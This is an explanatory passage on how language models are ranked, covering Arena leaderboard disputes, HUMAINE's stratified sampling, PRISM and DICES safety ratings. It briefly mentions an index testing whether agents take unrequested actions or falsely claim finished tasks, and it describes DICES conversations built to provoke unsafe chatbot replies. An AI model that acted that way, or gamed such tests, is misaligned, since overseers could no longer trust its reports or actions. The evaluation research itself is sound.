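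Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), require a developer who wants a score before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the ranking until it has retested it.

### Testing many versions and publishing the best

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that the experimental Maverick was one of many such variants. The researchers studied 2 million battles involving 243 models from 42 developers, and collected extra battles from the site between January and March 2025. In March alone, they counted 27 private Meta variants, plus 16 more on Arena's separate ranking for models that handle images. Google had 10 on the main site. They found none from universities.

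Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer battles than its rivals.

A developer who tests many variants and publishes only the best score will usually get a score that is too high, even if the variants are all the same. Suppose a company submits ten identical copies of a model whose true score is 1200. Chance will put some copies above 1200 and others below. In the September ranking, a model with about 2,900 votes had a confidence interval of ±11 points, which is a standard error of about 5.6. The highest of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard errors too high, so the company would publish about 1209. In symbols, for any number of variants $N$ of at least two,

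$$E[\max(\hat\beta_1, \dots, \hat\beta_N)] > E[\hat\beta_k]$$

where $\hat\beta_k$ is the estimated score of one variant. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that nobody has picked the results in this way.

The main dispute is over how much this matters. Singh and colleagues simulated it and give two inconsistent figures, a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 points from 20. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen how much the simulated variants differed, and that this choice determined the result. The objection is fair, since the first figure implies a standard deviation of about 65 points between variants and the second implies about 27.

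Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes come in. Luck alone would produce a similar gain, since the best of 50 identical copies would score about 13 points too high. If Arena pools old and new votes, another 3,000 votes after release would halve the error.

Singh and colleagues also tried it on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model without telling Arena, and the copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. But this doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer with many private variants can exploit that noise. Two different variants of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between, a gap a little larger than chance would usually produce.

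When variants really differ, picking the best one brings a gain that new votes won't remove. Arena finds this acceptable because a good test should help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues worry that developers will instead find the model that does best on Arena, which may not be the best for other purposes. Neither the simulation nor Arena's estimate can settle whether this happens. The Maverick episode suggests that a model's performance on Arena can differ greatly from its performance elsewhere, though it is a single, extreme case.

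Arena also disputed the study's other main claims:

| Claim by Singh and colleagues | Arena's reply |
|---|---|
| An unstated policy let a few favoured companies test many variants in private | The policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024, and any developer can submit as many variants as Arena has room for |
| Google received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 41 fully open-source models together received 8.9% | Open models account for 40.9% if the count includes models that anyone can download, such as Llama |
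| Some companies' models appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles and others' in only 3.3% | The best models appear more often to give users a better experience, whoever made them |
| Training on Arena data can improve a model's results by 112% | The test behind that figure used 500 fixed prompts and a model judge, with no human votes |

Arena partly conceded the first claim. It promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several variants, which its published policy had evidently not made clear. Arena also pointed out that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Some of those nine were part of the researchers' own experiment.

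The disagreement over open models is mostly about definitions. Besides the 8.9% for fully open-source models, Singh and colleagues report 29.7% for 83 models that anyone can download but with more restrictions. These add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. Differences between individual companies matter more. Developers who connect their own models to Arena can keep every prompt that visitors send those models, whereas others can get only public data or a fifth of the data on their models.

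Those prompts are useful for training. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data and compared it with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of prompts drawn from Arena. The model won 23.5% of the comparisons when the mixture contained no Arena data and 49.9% when it contained 70%. The Arena data helped little on other tasks. Arena correctly objects that this test doesn't measure human votes. The researchers answer that ArenaHard rankings correlate at 98.6% with Arena's, but that correlation comes from comparing many different models and doesn't show that training a model to do better on one will raise its score on the other by a similar amount.

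Singh and colleagues also counted 205 models that had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. Of the 205, 64% were open models. Once a model stops appearing, it is no longer compared with new opponents, and its score depends on old battles and prompts. Arena's reply did not dispute this finding about retired models. Arena promised to mark them clearly and now keeps a public list.

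Arena also added a "preliminary" label in September 2025 for models that developers had tested anonymously before release. The label stays until the model has received enough new votes. But Arena still doesn't publish every variant's score or limit each developer to about three private variants at a time, the two changes that would do most to prevent selective reporting. Its April 2026 policy lets developers test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw any variant.

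### How much the votes can bear

A few votes can decide which model ranks first. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, developed a fast way to find the votes that most affect a ranking. Removing 0.003% of the votes in their Arena data was enough to change the top model. The same share of the 9.2 million votes in November 2026 would be about 277 votes.

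These are the worst possible votes to lose, and removing the same number at random would almost never have this effect. The result is also less surprising given how close the leading models are. It hardly matters which of two practically equal models is first, and a handful of votes won't change a ranking that puts a 2026 model above one from 2023. Still, companies advertise first place, which is the least secure position in the table.

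Rankings from MT-Bench, the fixed set of 80 questions by Zheng and colleagues, were notably more stable. Huang and colleagues think this is probably because its human graders were experts and its authors chose the questions carefully. Some rankings based on crowd votes were more fragile than those based on model judges and others were less so, so replacing voters with a model would not reliably make a ranking more stable.

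Researchers have also warned that people could cast votes deliberately to push a model up or down.

A stable ranking could still reward the wrong things. Surge AI, a company that sells expert grading, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them, 39% strongly. Surge profits if developers lose faith in volunteers, so it isn't a neutral judge. The figure is also unlikely to hold for Arena as a whole. If voters always chose one answer or the other, tossing a coin would produce about 50% disagreement, and Arena's votes clearly aren't random. In the median pair of models that Lee examined, one model won 82% of the decisive votes. SummEval's crowd workers, by contrast, gave scores unrelated to which system wrote the summary.

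More plausibly, Surge's graders and Arena's voters often wanted different things. Someone who asks how to boil an egg may prefer a friendly answer with clear steps, even if it wrongly adds that cold water hardens the shell. An expert paid to check every statement would mark it down for that error. Arena's votes are good evidence of which answer people like when they read it, but weaker evidence of which is correct.

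### A business that also watches what agents do

Arena became a company in April 2025 and that September began selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses, giving them detailed analyses of how models perform with its users. Its annualised revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (Constantin, 2026). Annualised revenue is recent income projected over a full year, and Arena's could fall quickly because, as its chief executive acknowledged, customers pay for what they use and have no recurring subscriptions.

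In October 2026, investors put another $200 million into Arena at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Arena described itself in the announcement as a neutral third party. It does not build competing models, but some of the companies it ranks are also its customers, and volunteers supply the data it sells.

Votes are less useful for judging AI agents, which may work for an hour and produce a whole program or set of files. Few visitors would check two such results line by line. Since June 2026, Arena has therefore had a separate ranking for agents, which also uses people's reactions to the work, such as downloading the files, expressing disapproval or asking the agent to try again.

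These signs need as much checking as votes. One of them, called steerability, originally measured whether an agent fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. An agent that made more mistakes had more chances to score well, and one that got everything right the first time earned nothing. In September, Arena changed the measure to cover every turn it could judge. Two weeks later, Arena revised another sign, which counts failed commands. Its simple rules had missed some errors and flagged some commands that worked, so a model judge now decides which commands failed.

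On 8 October, Arena added an Alignment Index, which tests whether agents take actions nobody asked for, misattribute statements or facts, or pretend to have finished a task. OpenAI had several models near the top of the first ranking, while Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable ninth. In the vote-based text ranking six weeks later, Claude Opus 5.5 was fifth and OpenAI had no model in the top 15.

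## Sampling raters by age, ethnicity and politics: the HUMAINE study

Arena's voters are volunteers, so its ranking can't show whether older people or supporters of a particular party would prefer the same models. Researchers can find out by recruiting a set number of people from each group, a method called **stratified sampling**. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) used this method to recruit 23,404 people from Prolific to compare 28 models. The study and its public leaderboard are called HUMAINE.

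The HUMAINE study sampled raters from 22 groups. The United States and the United Kingdom each have three age groups (18–34, 35–54, and 55 and over) and four ethnic groups. The other eight groups are political, with Democrats, Republicans and independents in the US and supporters of five parties in the UK. Most people belong to several groups, and they could take part once for each, with full pay every time.

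### How participants compared two models

Each participant chose a topic and chatted with two anonymous models side by side, sending every message to both. Participants could grade the models after three turns, though the median conversation lasted six. The whole task took about 15 minutes. The researchers used GPT-4o mini to detect one-word messages and other signs of low effort, and removed anyone who received three warnings, which was less than 1.6% of participants.

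Sending the same messages to both models ensures that neither gets easier questions, but it can make the conversation unnatural. If one model's reply includes the question "Do you like the yolk runny?" and the participant types "yes", the other model receives an answer to a question that wasn't in its own reply.

Participants then compared the models on four criteria (task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation went, and trust, ethics and safety) and picked an overall winner. They could choose a tie for any of the five judgements. The 119,890 judgements come from about 24,000 comparisons, with one person answering all five questions about each. The answers overlap a great deal. According to Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which covers the project up to June 2026, a single underlying factor accounts for 65% of the variation in them, a halo effect like the one among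 SummEval's crowd workers.

At £9 an hour, each comparison cost about £2.25 in pay, or roughly £54,000 for the whole dataset. The pay per comparison was several times what CrowdRAG-25's workers earned per pair, but those workers only had to read.

Each of the 22 groups had its own tournament, in which a program based on TrueSkill, a rating system from online gaming, chose the pairs of models. The program estimates each model's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate, then picks pairs whose result is hard to predict, because a vote between the best model and the worst adds little information. Participants therefore saw more closely matched models than random pairing would have given them, which probably led to more ties.

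### A general score plus group adjustments

For the analysis, Petrova and colleagues pooled all the votes and used an extension of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for ties and for differences between groups. When a rater compares models $i$ and $j$, the advantage of $i$ is

$$\eta = (\theta_i - \theta_j) + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}(u_i - u_j)$$

Here $\theta$ is a model's general score, and $u$ is the sum of three adjustments to it, one each for the rater's age group, ethnic group and political group. Dividing by $\sqrt{3}$ keeps the three adjustments together on the same scale as a single one. The chances of each result are

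$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{\eta}}{Z}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{Z}, \qquad P(j \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{-\eta}}{Z}$$

where $Z = e^{\eta} + \nu + e^{-\eta}$ makes them add up to 1. The value of $\nu$ is higher for questions on which raters often declare a tie.

Suppose model A's general score is 0.2 higher than B's. The age adjustments favor A by 0.35 among younger raters and B by 0.35 among older ones, and ethnicity and politics make no difference. $\eta$ is then 0.40 for younger raters and almost zero for older ones. If $\nu$ is 0.22, which produces 10% ties between equal models, younger raters choose A 63% of the time and B 28% of the time, while older raters choose each 45% of the time.

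The program can separate the effects of age and politics because the data include many combinations of the two. It raises A's adjustment for the young if young people of every party prefer A, and its adjustment for Democrats if Democrats of every age do. The program also starts from the assumption that groups differ little, with a typical adjustment changing a model's share of decisive votes against an equal opponent by only about two percentage points. An adjustment therefore stays close to zero unless a group's votes consistently support a larger one.

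Adding the three adjustments together can miss preferences that depend on a combination of characteristics, such as when a model appeals to older Conservatives but not to older Labour voters. The researchers checked for such combinations using tie rates. In the US, the interaction between age and politics explained only 7% of the variation between subgroups, while in the UK the interaction between politics and ethnicity explained half. Some of that may be chance, since the UK data include only 26 observations from Black supporters of Reform UK. The researchers kept the simpler method because combinations of all three characteristics had a median of only 105 observations.

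### Reweighting to the census

Groups of equal size are good for comparing groups, but they don't match the population. Suppose a panel has 100 younger and 100 older raters, and a new model is preferred by 60% of the younger ones and 45% of the older ones. It wins with 52.5% of the votes. In a population where only 30% of people are younger, the expected result is

$$0.3 \times 60\% + 0.7 \times 45\% = 49.5\%$$

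so the model narrowly loses, although nobody has changed their mind. It would win only if more than a third of the population were younger.

This calculation is called **reweighting**, or post-stratification. In effect, each younger rater has 0.6 of a vote and each older rater has 1.4. The uneven weights make the result less precise, so the 200 votes give about the same precision as 172 from a panel with the right proportions.

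Petrova and colleagues reweight the adjustments instead of individual votes. For each model, they average the adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics, weighted by each group's share of the population, and add the result to the general score. They then calculate how many points the model would earn against the other 27, counting a win as one point and a tie as half. They describe the weights as census data, but neither country's census asks about party support, so the political weights must come from somewhere else.

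Reweighting works only if the raters in each group resemble the rest of that group. Someone over 55 who takes paid studies on Prolific is probably more comfortable with computers than most people that age, and giving that person's vote more weight doesn't fix this. The study also didn't stratify by gender, education or income.

### Age changed the ranking most

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. DeepSeek V3 was second, followed by a close group that included two Grok models and Mistral's Magistral Medium. Many lower-ranked models were too close to separate.

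A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18–34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older raters and ranked first among those aged 55 and over in both countries.

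Some of this movement must be due to chance. Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, or roughly 130 to 190 for each model. Petrova and colleagues don't report how much ranks would differ between random groups of that size, so the shifts of 1.3 and 1.5 places could be mostly noise. Age probably has a real effect, because chance alone should have moved the ranks about as much for ethnicity and politics as for age.

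HUMAINE's careful sampling doesn't seem to have changed the winner. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed votes from Arena's volunteers and also found Gemini 2.5 Pro to be the strongest model on average.

All three HUMAINE researchers work for Prolific, which sells access to participants. Prolific's *Beyond Technical Evals* promotes the leaderboard to AI labs and presents the company's diverse pool of participants as a reason to trust the results. The company benefits from finding that raters' backgrounds matter. The votes are public, so other researchers can check the rankings, but Prolific does not release the conversations.

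The models in the study date from 2025, and the leaderboard has changed since. *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard* (Bhatia, 2026), an article for Prolific, describes the leaderboard as of 10 July 2026, when it had 54 models. Three Google models and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led, while OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models entered at 27th, 36th and 38th. Gemini 2.5 Pro was still fifth in June. A new model gets about 1,100 comparisons, which Bhatia considers enough to place it in a tier but not to determine its rank.

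Rankings still differ between groups. Prolific reports that DeepSeek's models and Qwen's best model rank three to four places higher in the US than in the UK, while Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models rank three to four places higher in the UK. Early votes suggest that young Americans prefer GPT-5.6 Terra to GPT-5.5, although GPT-5.5 ranks eight places higher overall.

### Why most safety votes were ties

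Participants declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety in 65% of comparisons, but an overall tie in only 10%. They were judging the same pairs of models, so closely matched models can't explain the difference.

Most conversations probably gave people no reason to think about safety, which is a simpler explanation than the models being equally safe. About 72% were requests for information. Health was the most common subject, at 13%, followed by sport, technology and cooking. Someone who has asked two models for a recipe has little basis for judging which is more ethical.

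So many ties also make a study more expensive, because it needs more comparisons to get enough decisive votes. Detecting a 56% to 44% preference takes 731 decisive votes, which would require about 810 comparisons on the overall winner and nearly 2,100 on safety.

Collecting more votes still wouldn't make this a good safety test, because dangerous answers are rare. Suppose one model gives a dangerous answer in one of every 1,000 conversations and another in two. After 1,000 comparisons, the second model would on average have given one more dangerous answer than the first. Attentive raters should record a tie almost every time, even though one model gives dangerous answers twice as often as the other. Any votes that did pick a winner would mostly be about something else, such as the model's tone.

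The halo effect suggests that many of the decisive safety votes just repeated the overall verdict. But some raters seem to have judged trust separately. Prolific found that people who chose one model overall but trusted the other more were often discussing health, law, relationships or religion. Even then, they may have been judging how trustworthy an answer sounded, since someone who asks about a medicine may not know that the recommended dose is wrong.

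A high tie rate in ordinary conversations is therefore not evidence that models are equally safe, and a model's rank on this question is weak evidence of its safety. Petrova and colleagues recommend specialised scenarios that give raters something to judge. DICES, a dataset of safety ratings, instead uses about a hundred raters per conversation.

### Raters from more countries

HUMAINE covers only two countries. An earlier dataset, PRISM, has far fewer participants but covers many more countries. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries, also through Prolific. Their US and UK samples, of 300 people each, were matched to the census by age, ethnicity and gender, and they ran 33 smaller studies in other countries. Andrew Gordon, one of the Prolific staff who advised them, later co-wrote the HUMAINE paper.

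The participants first described themselves and how they wanted an AI model to behave. They then held six conversations in late 2023: two on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered the first message of each conversation, and participants scored each answer with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as 1 to 100. The conversation continued with the highest-scoring model. The researchers told all the models to stay under 50 words so that length would affect the scores less.

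Compared with the overall ranking, Mistral 7B rose seven places among participants in Africa, LLaMA 7B fell seven in Asia, and PaLM 2 fell four in the US. These are among the largest changes, and Kirk and colleagues found that rankings based on random samples of 100 people were noisy, so some of the regional differences may be due to chance.

They also tested what happens when a small panel chooses a model for everyone. They drew random panels from the US sample, let each pick its favourite model, and checked how much other people liked the choice. Smaller panels were more likely to pick a worse model. Models chosen by panels of 100 white people suited the population as a whole at least as well as those chosen by representative panels, but they left non-white people worse off, which an average over the whole population would not show.

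When participants saw the most popular model alongside three random ones, they chose it 45% of the time, which is short of a majority but above the 25% expected by chance.

PRISM suggests another explanation for HUMAINE's age gap. In PRISM, older participants talked more about elections and travel than younger ones. Models that are better at these subjects could rank higher with older people even if everyone has the same taste in answers. HUMAINE's participants also chose their own topics, so its rankings may partly reflect what each group asked about. Topics can't explain all disagreement, though, because PRISM participants who asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists, still preferred different answers.

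Researchers can remove the effect of topics by drawing every rater's prompts from the same set. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) did this for Meta in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts in a language of their country. For each prompt, they chose among an ordinary answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 and three answers that the researchers had selected to express different values. For example, a person who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" might prefer comfort based on faith or advice that doesn't mention religion.

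In all five countries, people varied widely in the values they preferred, while the answers of 21 leading models varied much less. In English, nearly all of them leaned towards secular values and self-expression, which matched only 41% of people's preferences.

| | HUMAINE | PRISM | Meta's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 23,404 | 1,500 | 15,000 |
| Countries | US and UK | 75, by birth | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India |
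| Recruitment | 22 groups on Prolific | Census-matched samples in the US and UK, smaller national samples elsewhere | Nationally representative samples by YouGov |
| Prompts | Participants' own | Participants' own, many about values or controversies | 60 fixed prompts |
| Grading | Compare two conversations on five questions | Score up to four answers from 1 to 100 | Choose one of four answers |

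Raters can't show a preference for a kind of answer they never see. When Zhang and colleagues had models generate sets of four answers in the usual way, only 15% of the sets contained one with traditional values. When they asked a model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values, the share rose to 60%. Training on PRISM's ratings also failed to teach a model to give traditional answers, because participants had seen too few of them. HUMAINE probably has the same problem. Its groups may look more alike than they are if both models give every group the same kind of answer.

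The researchers used the more varied answers to collect a second dataset, Community Alignment. It has 233,319 comparisons from people in the same five countries, with samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

### When age explains 1% of a vote

Knowing someone's demographic group reveals little about what they will prefer. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested this with people who had labelled texts as toxic or harmless. They built programs to predict each person's labels and found that adding details such as gender didn't significantly improve the predictions. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that a group's average describes its members. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) reports a similar result for language models, which could predict people's labels from examples of their earlier ones but not from their demographic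 details alone.

The same seems to hold for preferences between chatbots. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 PRISM participants two years later to compare four models based on Meta's Llama, without knowing which was which:

| Model | Chosen as the best first answer |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 22.0% |
| Trained on all participants' PRISM ratings | 28.5% |
| Also trained to adapt to each participant | 31.8% |
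| Given details about the participant in its prompt | 17.7% |

Most of the gain came from training on everyone's ratings, and tailoring the model to the individual added little. The model that received personal details did worse than the unmodified one, largely because it wrote shorter answers. Versions of that model given only demographic details scored 52 out of 100 on average, while versions also given a summary of the participant's past preferences scored 59.

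Prolific's own analysis also supports the objection. The company reports that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of how people judge. But the measurements behind this claim are of how much people write in their comments and how their five answers relate to each other, not which model they choose.

Even if the figure for choices were also 1%, groups could still prefer different models. Suppose 55% of younger raters and 45% of older raters prefer model A, and the two groups are the same size. The variance of individual votes is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each group's average is 0.05 from the overall average, so the share of the variance that age explains is

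$$\frac{0.05^2}{0.25} = 0.01$$

or 1%. Guessing each person's vote from their age would be right only 55% of the time. Yet A wins among younger people and loses among older ones, and with 1,000 votes from each group the difference would be clear. A 55% win rate is also about what Arena's top model could expect against the fifteenth in November 2026. In the reweighting example, where 60% of younger and 45% of older raters preferred the new model, age explains just 2.3% of the variance.

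Prolific makes the same argument. A slight tendency in individual raters, averaged over thousands of them, can move a model several places in the ranking, especially in the middle, where neighbouring models are almost equal.

Raters' demographics can explain little of the variance in ratings and still make a large difference to them. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), a study of people labelling sexist tweets, differences between tweets account for 92% of the variance, which leaves 8% for demographics and everything else. But Black annotators had 5.5 times the odds of white annotators of calling a tweet sexist. If a white annotator would call a tweet sexist half the time, a Black annotator would do so about 85% of the time.

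Much of the disagreement between individuals may also come from their own inconsistency, which no information about them could explain. When Kirk and colleagues had participants score four models and then rank them in the same session, the highest-scoring model was also ranked first only 68.8% of the time. Prolific could predict people's choices from their conversations with at most 66% accuracy. The company hasn't yet asked people to repeat a comparison, which would show how much of the remaining error is due to inconsistency.

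Group results are therefore a reasonable guide to which model a group will like, but not to which one a particular person will like. A company that makes an assistant for pensioners should look at older raters' preferences, especially when the leading models are close. It shouldn't expect a model to imitate those raters reliably from a description. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o played the part of each participant, using their demographic details and their own account of their values. It reproduced the overall popularity of the four models well, but it picked the participant's favourite only 40% of the time when it read their conversations and 32% when it held conversations of its own, compared with 25% for random guessing.

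For products that serve many groups, Khalaf and colleagues propose replacing the single ranking with a small set of winners. Their method chooses the mix of models whose lowest win rate in any group is as high as possible. They tested it on HUMAINE votes grouped by ethnicity and on Arena votes grouped by the language of the prompt. For Arena, the usual average favoured Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, while the new method chose a mix of four models. In both datasets, the new method raised win rates for the worst-served groups and slightly lowered them for the best-served groups.

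The Arena differences can be large. For the five most disputed pairs of models, two language groups drawn at random favoured different models 42% to 47% of the time, though some of this disagreement may be because a model writes better in one language than in another. The mix helps only if a company can offer several models. A company that can afford to run just one still has to decide which group's preferences matter most.

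## Safety ratings from a hundred people per conversation: the DICES data

HUMAINE's participants usually declared a tie on safety, because an ordinary chat, such as one about a recipe, gives people little to judge. DICES, short for Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety, contains 1,340 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *DICES Dataset*). At least 60 people rated each conversation, compared with the usual three to five.

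The chatbot ran on LaMDA, an early Google language model. Each conversation has at most five turns, and raters judge the chatbot's last reply. The dataset has two parts:

| | DICES-990 | DICES-350 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 990 | 350 |
| Raters | 173, in the US and India | 123, all in the US |
| Raters removed as unreliable | 13 | 19 |
| Conversations per rater | Some | All 350 |
| Ratings per conversation | 60–70 | 104, after the removals |
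| Safety questions | 24 | 16 |
| Recruitment balanced by | Country and gender | Age and ethnicity |
| Expert safety labels | None | All conversations |

In DICES-350, raters first said whether they could understand the conversation. They then answered eight questions about harmful content, four about unfair bias, one about misinformation, one about political opinions and two about company policy, such as whether the chatbot had promoted a brand. The options were "Yes", "No" and "Unsure". Any "Yes" made the rater's overall verdict "unsafe". If there was no "Yes", any "Unsure" made it "unsure".

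Under this rule, promoting a brand counts as much as encouraging violence. A rater who wrongly clicks "Yes" 1% of the time will also call 15% of harmless conversations unsafe when there are 16 questions (1 − 0.99¹⁶), and 21% with the 24 questions of DICES-990, so the two parts' overall verdicts aren't directly comparable.

Just over 60% of the verdicts in DICES-350 were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". Google's safety experts were stricter. They disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of the conversations, including 30% where the expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe". The researchers aimed to choose a set of conversations in which roughly half were unsafe. If the experts did rate about half of them unsafe, the crowd's majority rated about three in five of those safe.

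### Differences between groups

In one conversation, a user wrote "let's look for the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied "Great! I will be here when you return!" *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 61 of the 104 raters called this unsafe and 35 called it safe. Among Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of white raters. The researchers suggest that the history of violence against Black Americans explains the gap.

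To see whether such gaps were common, they analysed all 101,286 verdicts in both parts of DICES, using a statistical model that separates the effects of demographics from differences in how strict raters are and how bad conversations are. Ethnicity and gender had little clear effect separately, but some combinations of the two had a clear one. East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than white men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely to do so than white raters of either gender.

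Ethnicity also affected how strongly raters reacted to severe content. Indigenous raters' estimated chance of saying "unsafe" rose from 20% on conversations that experts called benign to 53% on those they called extreme. For white raters, it rose by 11 percentage points. However, there were only ten Indigenous raters, and they came from very different peoples. Including combinations of characteristics also hardly improved the model's predictions.

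The effect of age is unclear because Homan and colleagues contradict themselves. In their results section, they link each step up in age group to 35% fewer "safe" ratings, but in their discussion they describe younger raters as more likely to say "unsafe".

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, looked instead at whether people in a group agree with each other more than with outsiders. They calculated Krippendorff's alpha within each group, calculated a similar statistic for pairs of one member and one outsider, and divided the first figure by the second. A ratio above 1 means the group has a shared view that sets it apart. To check for chance, they repeatedly shuffled the raters' demographic profiles and recalculated the figures. These are the combinations of ethnicity and gender in DICES-350 that stood out:

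| Group | Raters | Agreement within the group | Agreement with outsiders | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latina women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

White men chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one, compared with about two to one for all raters. Grouping raters only by ethnicity would hide this, because white women had no such shared view. Asian women agreed with each other least, possibly because DICES-350 has a single Asian category. That category may include both East and South Asian women, whom Homan and colleagues found leaning in opposite directions.

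These groups are small, and only the white men's ratio remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. All the agreement figures are low, so a rater's group again predicts that person's verdicts poorly.

DICES provides less evidence about differences between countries. Homan and colleagues' model includes ethnicity but not country. They found that South Asian raters' verdicts differed far more between the two parts of the dataset than white raters' did. Only DICES-990 had raters in India, but the two parts also used different conversations and different numbers of questions.

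Prabhakaran and colleagues found clearer regional differences in another dataset, D3, in which 4,309 people from 21 countries rated the offensiveness of social media posts. The ratio of agreement within a group to agreement with outsiders was 1.31 for North Americans and 1.40 for Western Europeans aged 18 to 30. It was 2.2 for people over 50 in China and culturally related countries, mainly because their agreement with outsiders was so low (0.06), since their agreement with each other was only 0.14.

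### What a small panel misses

Suppose a fifth of potential raters belong to a group whose members flag a certain answer half the time, and nobody else ever flags it. A randomly chosen rater then has a 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% chance of flagging it, and the chance that none of $n$ raters does is $0.9^n$. Three raters will all miss the problem 73% of the time, and forty will all miss it about 1.5% of the time.

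A majority vote would still lose the objection. With three raters, at least two must flag the answer, which happens 2.8% of the time. With forty, at least 21 must flag it, which practically never happens. The extra raters therefore help only if the team looks at what share flagged the answer and who those raters were.

A team that knows which group to ask needs fewer raters. Six members of that group would all miss the problem only 1.6% of the time, about the same as for forty random raters. But often the team doesn't know in advance who will object.

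It also can't treat every flag as a real objection. If each rater mistakenly flags 2% of harmless answers, a panel of forty will flag 55% of them at least once.

Even when most people consider a conversation unsafe, a small panel's label depends on who is on it. If raters in general judge the lynching conversation as the DICES raters did, a random panel of three would label it unsafe by majority vote 63% of the time. A panel of three Black raters would do so 78% of the time, and a panel of three white raters 30% of the time.

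### Error to remove or information to keep

Programs such as MACE assume that each item has one correct label and that raters who disagree with it are wrong. This makes sense if the question is whether a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose of a medicine, because raters who don't notice the danger are mistaken.

Aroyo and colleagues argue that safety often has no single correct label, because people's experiences affect what they find threatening or demeaning. For example, a majority vote among people outside a religion is a poor way to decide whether a joke insults it. The researchers therefore publish every rater's answers instead of an aggregated label, and they describe differences between raters as diversity rather than bias.

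Google's experts may have differed from the crowd because they recognised dangers that ordinary people overlooked, or because they applied company rules that most people don't share.

Systematic differences between groups are some evidence that disagreement is more than carelessness, since random clicking wouldn't vary by ethnicity. Disagreement that doesn't follow group lines may also be sincere, because people in the same group have different opinions too. Each rater in DICES-350 judged each conversation only once, so researchers can't tell from the data whether a rating was a settled opinion or a slip. Aroyo and colleagues and Prabhakaran and colleagues both acknowledge that researchers need better ways to tell useful disagreement from error.

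Even the DICES researchers had to use disagreement as a warning sign. They checked for raters who disagreed with others unusually often, gave the same answer too many times, or worked unusually fast or slowly. These checks could flag an honest person with rare opinions, so the researchers read flagged raters' answers before removing anyone. This sensible safeguard relies on the researchers recognising a sincere opinion that few others hold.

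### Scoring a model against a range of answers

If a team keeps the disagreement, it needs a way to score a model judge against many answers instead of one. Suppose raters are split on a conversation, and two models predict the split:

| | Safe | Unsure | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Model A | 70% | 5% | 25% |
| Model B | 94% | 1% | 5% |

**Accuracy** compares only the most common answers. Both models score 100% because "safe" is the most common answer in every row, even though model B misses nearly all of the raters' concern.

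**Total variation** adds up the differences between the model's shares and the raters'. In Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, the formula for one conversation is

$$\text{TV} = \sum_m |P(m) - Q(m)|$$

where $P(m)$ is the share of raters who gave answer $m$ and $Q(m)$ is the model's share. Model A's error is 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.20, and model B's is 0.68. The researchers average this over all conversations, or count how often each model comes closer to the raters, a measure they call **wins**.

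**KL divergence** penalises a model heavily for giving almost no weight to an answer that many people chose:

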